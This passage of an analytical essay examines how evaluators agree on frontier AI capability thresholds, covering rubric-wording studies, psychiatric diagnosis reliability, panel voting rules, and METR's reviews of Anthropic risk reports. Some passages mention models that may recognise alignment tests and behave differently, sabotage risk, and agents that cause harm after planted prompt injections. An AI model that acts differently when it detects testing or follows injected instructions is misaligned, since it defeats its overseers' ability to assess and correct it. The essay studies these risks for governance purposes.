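This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to determine that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold. It also relied on other evidence: it expected even one critical failure to make a plan unworkable, and participants averaged almost six. Anthropic admitted that the rule-out was less clear than it would have liked. But for this test to rule out a crossing, the top of the interval should have been below 2, and it was not under any realistic assumption about the spread of scores.

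Other results were just as close to their thresholds. On one set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a rule-out threshold of 0.6. On a set of hard programming problems, it solved 21 of 45, just below the required half. If those problems are a sample of similar ones, the interval for its success rate is 33 to 61 percent. Opus 4.6 later scored 0.79 on a virology task with a threshold of 0.8. Anthropic described this score as "at" the threshold, but another evaluator could have called it below.

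With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which it considered more representative of how hard it is to turn a written plan into laboratory work. The card lists no threshold for the score multiple. In the later trial of Mythos Preview, 12 participants averaged 4.3 critical failures. That would have met the old threshold, though by too little to rule out chance. It was far above the new one, and even the best plan had two critical failures. Evaluators who repeated the trial would therefore probably agree under the new threshold and often disagree under the old one, but that doesn't establish that 1.8 is the right threshold.

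## Check whether more specific wording raised agreement

There appears to be no published experiment in which evaluators applied a vague and a precise version of the same AI risk threshold. The case for precise wording is therefore extrapolated from studies of people who diagnosed patients, rated hazards in cars or sorted political texts, and of AI models that graded summaries and transcripts. Most of these raters judged many short, familiar cases, whereas an evaluator of a frontier model judges one unfamiliar case from a large body of evidence and may work for a company that wants a particular answer.

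### One codebook, before and after

The most direct test comes from political science, where researchers sort texts using a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated sorting tasks from 14 published studies. The three researchers separately labelled 100 texts from each study, with no training and no discussion of hard cases. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

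They then rewrote one codebook, for deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. With the original version, alpha was 0.27 and an average pair of coders agreed on 64 percent of texts. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha rose to 0.64, which would mean raw agreement of about 82 percent if the balance of labels stayed the same.

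The gain is large, but the coders had written the new rules themselves and had already labelled the same texts. Nobody relabelled the texts with the old codebook, so practice may explain part of the rise. The new score of 0.64 is still just below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667.

Thirteen AI models also used both codebooks. Most of the recent models agreed more with the three people when using the new codebook, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Some of this improvement could come from the people becoming more consistent, but the models had no memory of earlier sessions and could learn the new rules only by reading them. Two small, older models did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

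The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as the people did. In the more reliable tasks, two randomly chosen models would disagree about 7.5 percent of the time on texts where the people were unanimous, and 25 percent of the time where the people were divided. An organiser could therefore test a draft threshold on several AI models to find the contested cases before paying experts to judge them.

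### Rewriting only the contested clauses

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this kind of repair with better controls. Five AI judges from three companies scored texts against rubrics (written marking criteria). An AI editor then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and, for comparison, an equal number of other clauses. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

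| Material | Original rubric | Contested clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Everyday dialogue | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |

Only the news summaries met the standard. When the editor rewrote the whole news summary rubric without knowing where the judges disagreed, alpha was 0.570, no better than with the original. Finding the contested clauses first seems to have mattered more than trying to make the wording clearer in general. In the medical conversations, the rewritten clauses applied to only 15 percent of cases, so even a real improvement would have been hard to see.

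The judges did not come measurably closer to human experts on any of the three. Han and Kim suggest that an editor who resolves an ambiguous clause may pick a meaning the experts didn't have in mind. A consultant could make the same mistake with a threshold by rewriting "significantly help" without asking the company what it meant.

Human and AI agreement can also differ for reasons that have little to do with wording. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five AI judges and three people scored the same answers. Agreement between AI and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among people when they rated task quality, but only 58 and 66 percent as high on two more subjective rubrics. A pilot with AI models can locate unclear words, but people still have to test the revised wording.

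One medical clause is worded negatively, so a response passes only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, an AI judge correctly explained that a response should fail because it had asked such questions, but then recorded it as passing. Another judge gave the same wrong score. Thresholds often contain similar negatives, such as a rule-out that holds if a model does not exceed some score, so an evaluator applying one could also report the opposite of what they concluded.

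*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push them, found a larger effect. Six AI coders labelled 198 transcripts. Their kappa with the author's labels was 0.68 to 0.81 under rules written before the study's codebook, and 0.84 to 0.91 under the codebook. The coders and transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the rules. But the author wrote both the codebook and the labels, so these figures measure how well the written rules convey one person's interpretation.

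In the same study, three other AI models read the codebook's 17 categories and predicted which ones readers would apply most consistently. Their ranking had a correlation of only 0.29 with the actual agreement among three human coders. The human coders' patterns of agreement also matched one another only loosely, at 0.29 to 0.65, so there was little consistent pattern to predict. Even so, finding a rule clear when reading it is poor evidence that evaluators will agree on how to apply it.

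Many other studies only observe that raters agree more on concrete questions. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two AI judges scored answers on four criteria and agreed most on the only countable one, whether an answer combined at least two papers. Caban found a similar gap between factual and interpretive questions. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of wording, because the criteria measure different things. The first of these papers notes that a proper test would word the same criterion at several levels of detail.

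### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatry has the longest record of replacing loose descriptions with explicit criteria. Around 1970, a comparison of diagnoses in the United States and Britain found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones. In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss reanalysed the evidence on the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis and concluded that reliability "is not good". In 1980, the third edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-III, introduced explicit criteria for each disorder.

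*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) collects kappas from before and after. It includes figures from a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, which tested diagnostic criteria before DSM-III, and from the field trials of DSM-5, the edition published in 2013.

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss | Helzer and colleagues | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
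|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar disorder | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The second and fourth columns cast doubt on whether explicit criteria solved the problem, although the first and third alone suggest that they did. With criteria, Helzer and colleagues found much better agreement on mania and anxiety than Spitzer and Fleiss had, but almost no improvement on schizophrenia. DSM-5 also has explicit criteria, yet its trials produced lower kappas for schizophrenia and anxiety than the 1974 analysis. Kappa for schizophrenia rose by 0.24 when criteria were introduced, but was 0.35 lower in a later trial that also used them.

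Much else changed between the trials. The highest DSM-III figures were for broad groups of disorders, and psychiatrists can agree on these more easily than on specific diagnoses. The mania row, for instance, covers all mood disorders in the first and third columns. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* explains that the DSM-III trials concentrated on reliability, and the DSM-5 trials on whether the diagnoses were practical and useful in clinics. The DSM-5 trials also compared separate assessments of the same patient, who may have given different answers the second time.

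The standard for acceptable agreement also fell. Spitzer and Fleiss considered only a kappa above 0.7 satisfactory, but in the DSM-5 trials anything from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good". A company that reported its evaluators' agreement only in words could likewise lower its standard and present a decline as a success.

Evaluators may agree more when they follow a fixed procedure as well as shared criteria. *Navigating young minds* tested a Greek version of a structured interview, in which clinicians apply the DSM-5 criteria to young patients using standard questions. Kappa was 0.84 for major depression and 0.73 for generalised anxiety, compared with 0.28 and 0.20 in the DSM-5 field trials. The higher figures come from only 18 and 9 interviews, and the patients and study design were different, so the procedure probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An equivalent AI threshold would specify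 the harness and task set as well as define the capability.

Boberg and colleagues also ran their own study in 2025, giving written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who chose from a list of 30 diagnoses in the international classification ICD-10. Everyone who judged a case had the same information, much as in a dossier trial. Alpha was 0.48, and two doctors gave the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time.

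Some cases were easy, and 94 percent of doctors recognised bipolar disorder in one. But in another case, 41 percent diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37 percent schizophrenia. When a patient shows signs of several disorders, ICD-10 gives precedence to the higher-ranked one, but the doctors did not apply this rule consistently. They had no instructions to work through the criteria, and many probably went by overall impression. Evaluators could also apply a threshold's footnotes inconsistently unless they have to record a finding for each condition.

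### Hazard ratings for cars

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, rate each hazard on three scales: how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. A table converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, adds no special requirements. The others run from A to D, with D the strictest.

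Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, asked 12 experts to rate two hazards of a slow driverless pod. The experts worked in three groups of four, whose members changed after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they received numerical rules for rating severity and controllability. One severity rule depended on the type of obstacle and the speeds of the pod and the obstacle.

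| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Still no agreement | All A |

According to the abstract, the rules reduced variation, but these results only weakly support this. Agreement got worse when the rules first appeared. By the time all three groups chose A for the second hazard, the experts had discussed it four times and carried arguments from group to group, so they might have converged without any rules.

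The groups disagreed even about the hazard they all rated A. In the last round, two groups gave it the lowest injury rating and the third gave it a higher one. Both ratings can lead to an A because the standard's table can assign the same level to a less severe injury that is harder to avoid and a worse one that is easier to avoid. An agreement trial that recorded only the final verdict would have missed this difference and counted the result as full agreement.

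Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rule for rating how often the situation arises because they expected everyone to give the same answer. For the first hazard, the groups varied most on that rating. The researchers also shortened their rules for the workshop and left out the type of collision, so experts made their own assumptions about it. A specific rule can therefore shift the disagreement to whatever it leaves out.

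### Software flaws and climate forecasts

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Evaluators answer fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the target system, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent answers even for common types of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68 percent gave a different severity rating from their first. The study shows that a formula can't make scores consistent when people answer its questions differently, but it had no vaguer system for comparison, so it doesn't rule out that the fixed questions improved agreement.

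Climate reports offer a simpler test, because the only change is adding a numerical range to a phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines phrases such as "very likely" as ranges of probabilities. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how people in 24 countries understood these phrases. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Their estimates were closer to the panel's definitions when the sentence included the numerical range.

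The experiment measured whether readers understood the panel, which is slightly different from whether they agreed with one another. The result is still encouraging for words such as "likely" and "plausible" in AI thresholds, where a company could easily add a numerical range. It gives less reason to expect that a number would make evaluators agree on a phrase like "functionally substitute", because they would also have to decide what the number measures.

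### A detailed severity scale for AI agents

High agreement under a detailed scale doesn't prove that the detail caused it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, July 2026) proposed a scale for the harm an AI agent does after an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The scale runs from level 0, no harm, to level 6, depending on whether the agent's action is reversible, affects other people or gives someone new access.

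Three AI judges from different companies graded 188 records of agents' actions, and alpha was 0.91. But the published counts show that the program that supplied the reference ratings put 173 of the 188 records at level 0 or level 4, and none at level 1 or 2. The judges mostly had to distinguish agents that had done nothing harmful from agents that had sent something to an outsider, which is much easier than using seven levels. There was also no vaguer version of the scale, so nobody knows what alpha would have been without the detail.

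All three judges made the same error at the top of the scale. Level 6 is for a chain of harmful actions that escalates, such as sending information to an outsider and then deleting the record. The sample contained only three such chains, and the judges scored each of them at level 4. Owiredu-Ashley treats this as a shared blind spot and concludes that the program is still needed.

The wording may be partly responsible. The judges were instructed to score the "single worst outcome", which directs attention away from sequences. On the scale, sending an email to an outsider is level 4 and deleting one is level 3, so a literal reader could reasonably deny that sending and then deleting is an escalation. The judges may have agreed with one another because they all followed the text, while the program implemented what its author meant.

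### Training and examples

Training may explain some of the agreement attributed to more specific wording. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) searched for published figures on how well people agree about various concepts. The high figures came almost entirely from trained coders who used a closed codebook. Untrained raters, or raters with different politics, agreed far less on the same concepts, such as sarcasm. Because the trained coders also had a codebook, this comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording.

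Khastgir and colleagues cite a study of a system for classifying the causes of accidents, in which training improved reliability but left significant variation. General experience made even less difference in the psychiatric survey, where alpha was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among trainee psychiatrists, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for adding examples are mixed. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a marking guide for school essays with added context and three sample essays. On one set of essays, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores for ideas and the human scores rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Llama 3.1's correlation for ideas stayed at 0.55, and its correlation for organisation fell slightly. The human scorers used the original guide throughout, and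 the context and sample essays were added together, so the study doesn't show how examples would affect human evaluators.

In Han and Kim's experiment, the editor added examples to 16 of the 23 uncontested clauses it rewrote and to 12 of the 23 contested ones. Rewriting the contested clauses still raised agreement more on news summaries, so examples alone can't explain that gain. However, the uncontested clauses also had less disagreement to remove.

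No study here directly compares training, examples and wording. Wording and published examples are more practical for a public threshold, because outside evaluators can use them without attending the developer's training.

### How large a gain to expect

The measured gains in alpha or kappa range from nothing, in two of Han and Kim's three tests, to 0.37 in the political science task. The best-controlled positive result is a gain of 0.07. The largest gain came where the original rules were badly underspecified and the people applying the new rules had written them, so a company shouldn't expect the same gain with outside evaluators.

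How much these gains would matter for a threshold depends on how often evaluators answer "crossed". If they do so in 17.5 percent of cases, as in the earlier 40-case example, a rise in kappa from 0.27 to 0.64 would increase the share of crossings that a second evaluator confirms from 40 to 70 percent. A rise of 0.07 would add only about 6 percentage points.

Better wording also doesn't help when evaluators understand a rule the same way but want different things from it. For the mental health experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, a more detailed scoring guide could at most have specified whose clinical view to apply.

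A company can only learn how much its own rewrite helped by running a trial. The political science rewrite raised raw agreement by roughly 18 points. The 24-dossier design described earlier would probably miss even a gain that large, but the larger version, with 64 difficult dossiers, would probably detect it.

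## Decide what follows when evaluators still disagree

Better wording reduces disagreement but won't end it, so a company or regulator has to decide in advance how to investigate disagreements and what to do with the model in the meantime.

### Find the cause of the split

1. Keep the first verdicts, with each evaluator's probability and written reasons, so that nobody can quietly replace them.
2. Check that everyone judged the same model version, on the same date, against the same edition of the threshold.
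3. Compare the written reasons.
4. Exchange evidence. If some of it must stay secret, list what each evaluator couldn't see.
5. Ask every evaluator to judge again separately, including those whose first verdict was convenient.
6. Repeat any test whose result was close to the line.
7. Ask those who still disagree what finding would change their minds, and how probable a crossing must be before they would answer "crossed".

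The answers usually point to one or more of six causes.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Evaluators accept the same facts but define a phrase differently | Report a verdict under each reading, then have the company fix the text |
| Evidence | Verdicts converge after the exchange | Give everyone the same material |
| Chance | Repeated tests fall on both sides of the line | Do more runs, or answer "undecided" near the line |
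| Judgement about the world | Evaluators have the same evidence but make different forecasts | Record the forecasts and a date for checking them |
| Values | Evaluators give similar probabilities but want different levels of proof | Have whoever is accountable for the decision choose the level openly |
| Interests | An evaluator stands to gain from one verdict | Disclose the interest, and replace the evaluator if it is serious |

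When evaluators disagree, it helps to check the date of each evaluation. In the first week of November 2026, as Cotra noted, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. Days later, the company stated that it had met it. Two evaluators working a week apart could have given different answers and both reported the company's position correctly.

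An internal survey at Anthropic is an example of comparing evaluators' reasons badly. The company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

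The follow-up uncovered a problem with wording, but Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other eleven had misread the threshold in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR rated this a minor issue, and the summaries it received showed no sign of strong pressure on the five. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have avoided this doubt.

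The dispute over Anthropic's July models also looks smaller when the reasons are compared, because much of the apparent disagreement came from what Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version than in the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used almost the same wording in its verdict of "plausible".

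Evidence can greatly change evaluators' views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it examined Anthropic's data, but then estimated it at about two. He adds that including recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Even with identical data, evaluators have to choose an analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Two evaluators who prefer different analyses disagree about the world, and exchanging more documents may not help. They can still agree on what each expects to see by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" with 22 forecasters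 and subject experts who disagreed about AI's risk to humanity over the next century. Evaluators of a single model have an easier job, because they can check many of their forecasts within months.

### When experts apply different principles

Some disagreements would remain after all seven steps. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the January 2026 study of mental health advice, researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 answers from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

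The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. For a single psychiatrist, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. With all the scales pooled, the correlation was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three.

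The experts' ratings differed systematically. On the boundaries scale, which measured how clear an answer was about the limits of an AI, Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, Expert C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat.

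Clearer wording could probably make their scores match. All three could apply a rule such as "give no more than 2 unless the answer states that it comes from an AI". But whoever wrote this rule would have sided with Expert C, and Expert A would still think good answers were being marked down, so they would disagree about the guide instead of the scores. Someone has to choose between their views, and it is better to do so openly than to present the choice as a clarification.

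The researchers also doubt that more discussion would help, since one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical position, or all three might just conform. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither expert's judgement, so the researchers call the way ratings are combined a policy choice.

A study of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't show how common such splits are. Each rated each answer only once, so some of the disagreement could be personal inconsistency. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the area of most disagreement, but its table shows slightly more disagreement on answers that reinforce hallucinations. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, then treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, which fits a generally strict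 approach only if higher scores mean more harm. The boundaries result doesn't depend on how the harm scales are read, and it is hard to explain as carelessness.

Evaluators can split in the same way over an AI threshold when they want different levels of proof. The study recommends that experts declare their approach before they start rating. Evaluators could likewise state the level of proof they require beforehand, so that readers can tell a cautious evaluator from one who found worse evidence.

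### Combine the verdicts

Someone eventually has to turn several verdicts into one decision. Suppose that three evaluators each miss a real crossing 20 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If any one "crossed" verdict is enough, the panel misses a crossing only when all three evaluators miss it, but it raises a false alarm whenever at least one of them does:

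missed crossings = 0.2³ = 0.008

false alarms = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

Under majority rule, the panel is wrong when at least two evaluators are wrong:

missed crossings = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

false alarms = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The last two columns of the table are for a panel whose evaluators are not independent. In half of the cases, they all rely on one shared test, so they are all right or all wrong together. Each evaluator's own error rates stay the same.

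| Rule | Missed, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% |

Requiring all three evaluators to agree is a poor rule for a safety threshold, because a panel with independent errors would miss almost half of all crossings. The choice between the any-one rule and majority rule depends on how many models really cross and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 100 of 1,000 models have crossed and errors are independent, the any-one rule misses about 1 crossing and raises 244 false alarms, while majority rule misses about 10 and raises 25. The any-one rule is therefore better only if a missed crossing is more than about 23 times as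 bad as a false alarm. If half of the models had crossed, it would be better if a miss were more than about 2.5 times as bad.

A factor of 23 seems easy to defend for a threshold about pandemic weapons, but harder if a false alarm means halting a useful model for months.

Shared errors weaken the any-one rule most, raising its miss rate from 0.8 to 10.4 percent. Even if only one case in ten depended on a shared test, the miss rate would rise to 2.7 percent, more than three times the rate when errors are independent. Adding evaluators who use the same harness or read the same company summary therefore gives much less protection than the simple formula implies.

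These calculations also assume that there is a right answer. When experts disagree about principles, the majority view depends mostly on who chose the panel. Two psychiatrists who think like Expert A would outvote Expert C every time, but a panel with two who think like Expert C and one who thinks like Expert A would reach the opposite result.

### Act while the question is open

A company can also choose an action without deciding who is right. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not determined that the model had done so. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology that August on similar grounds.

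The reasoning is that safeguards are worth having if

probability of a crossing × harm they would prevent > cost of the safeguards

Suppose that the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the model had crossed the threshold. They are then worth having if the probability that it crossed is above 5 percent. An evaluator who puts that probability at 30 percent and answers "not crossed" should support the safeguards, and so should one who puts it at 60 percent and answers "crossed". They don't need to resolve their disagreement about the model before making the decision.

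When a response is expensive, evaluators who disagree about the probability of harm may also disagree about whether to act. If a halt would cost $5 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm, it is worth the cost only if the probability of that harm is above 25 percent. An evaluator who estimates 40 percent would support the halt, while one who estimates 10 percent would oppose it. The company would then have to settle the factual question or choose which evaluator to follow.

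"Cannot rule out" also needs to be defined as a probability. One evaluator may rule out a crossing at a probability of 5 percent, and another only at 0.1 percent. The phrase will probably cover more models as tests become too easy for them. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August verdict on AI research partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements.

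A precautionary determination can also let a company avoid finding the answer. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to pay for the tests that would settle the question, and nobody learns whether the threshold was in the right place. The company should therefore record the verdict as undecided, name the evidence that would resolve it, and set a date to review it. It also needs to know exactly which safeguards the determination requires, which was the issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

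### When outsiders review a company's verdict

Most published disagreement about determinations comes from reviews in which an outside group examines a company's argument, often without running new tests. METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's arguments this way. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and agreed with that claim.

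Later reviews raised more disagreements. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect bad behaviour, since the model might have recognised them as tests.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its agreement relied partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Some of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than it supports the way Anthropic reached it.

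METR graded five of the report's claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether it agreed. This revealed a disagreement that a single overall verdict would have hidden. METR agreed with four of the claims but was uncertain about the other, that a model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low. It argued that progress might still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people chose only the general direction.

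METR's most useful criticism concerned the staff survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1 percent. Unanimous answers could hide a large disagreement and couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent, surveying more people and removing wording that presented the survey as a way to rule the capability out.

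The company usually has some control over what an outside reviewer publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review but made no redactions. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic had the same veto over the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from the company's internal report and made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, but did not change their conclusions.

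For its November assessment of AI research, METR had far more access and could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A third evaluator can't use the public version to check which of the two judged the evidence better. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more routine solution: auditors would give unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

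A company may also decide not to request an external review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August edition, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one for that report but had not done so.

Companies often leave no public record of acting on what outsiders find. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. Of 179 findings they classed as significant risks, 154 (86 percent) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. They counted a response only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so companies may have fixed some of these problems without outsiders being able to tell.

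### Publish the differences and check for conflicts of interest

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, asked companies to make such disagreements visible. It did so in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter had more than 100 signatories at publication, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and later more than 200. The signatories want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff. They would allow only time-limited redactions, for purposes such as security and privacy. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

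Publishing the differences would let outsiders see whether a verdict was unanimous or only narrowly supported. The letter doesn't specify what a company should do when its evaluators disagree, so the company would still need a rule for combining their verdicts.

The letter cites the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. Transluce, the evaluation non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, dates the standard to December 2025 on its *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish a policy on them.

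Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have serious gaps. The employment question in AEF-1 covers only evaluation staff who *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor, so it misses people who left recently, finished a consulting job or are discussing an offer. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where METR correctly answered "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed more than the question required.

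Another gap in AEF-1 is that it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's ownership stake. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He compares AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panel member with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI company could adopt the same rule for split verdicts.

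His first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes overlapping staff, boards and funders across the forum's members. Some of this overlap is already public. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control, and it had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

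Bak-Coleman identifies ways a conflict of interest could go unnoticed, but doesn't show that one changed a verdict. His criticism still matters for combining verdicts, because evaluators with the same funders and former colleagues may make the same mistakes. Suppose one of the three evaluators in the worked example always answers "not crossed", and the other two remain independent. Under the any-one rule, the share of crossings missed rises from 0.8 to 4 percent. Under majority rule, it rises from 10.4 to 36 percent, because both other evaluators now have to detect the crossing. If all three must agree, the panel never reports a crossing.

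Disclosure lets readers discount a biased verdict, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing its evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. It would also let companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions.

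## Check that the precise threshold still tracks the risk

Clear wording, equal access and a good voting rule can all bring evaluators' verdicts closer together, but they don't show that the threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones. Some critics of precise thresholds argue that precision makes this problem worse, because what evaluators can measure exactly is often different from the harm people fear.

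### How agreement limits validity

Classical test theory, the statistics behind school and psychological tests, has a formula for how much unreliable verdicts weaken a threshold:

actual correlation = ideal correlation × √reliability

The correlation between evaluators' verdicts and the actual danger is 0 if the verdicts carry no information about danger and 1 if they match it perfectly. It equals the correlation evaluators would achieve if they applied the threshold without error, multiplied by the square root of the verdicts' reliability. The error-free correlation can't be more than 1, so the actual correlation can't be more than the square root of the reliability. If two evaluators answer "crossed" equally often and make independent mistakes, Cohen's kappa can serve as the reliability.

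In the earlier example of 40 cases, kappa was 0.48, which limits the correlation to √0.48 = 0.693. Suppose that dangerous models are as common as "crossed" verdicts were, at 17.5 percent. The largest share of them that a single evaluator could catch is then

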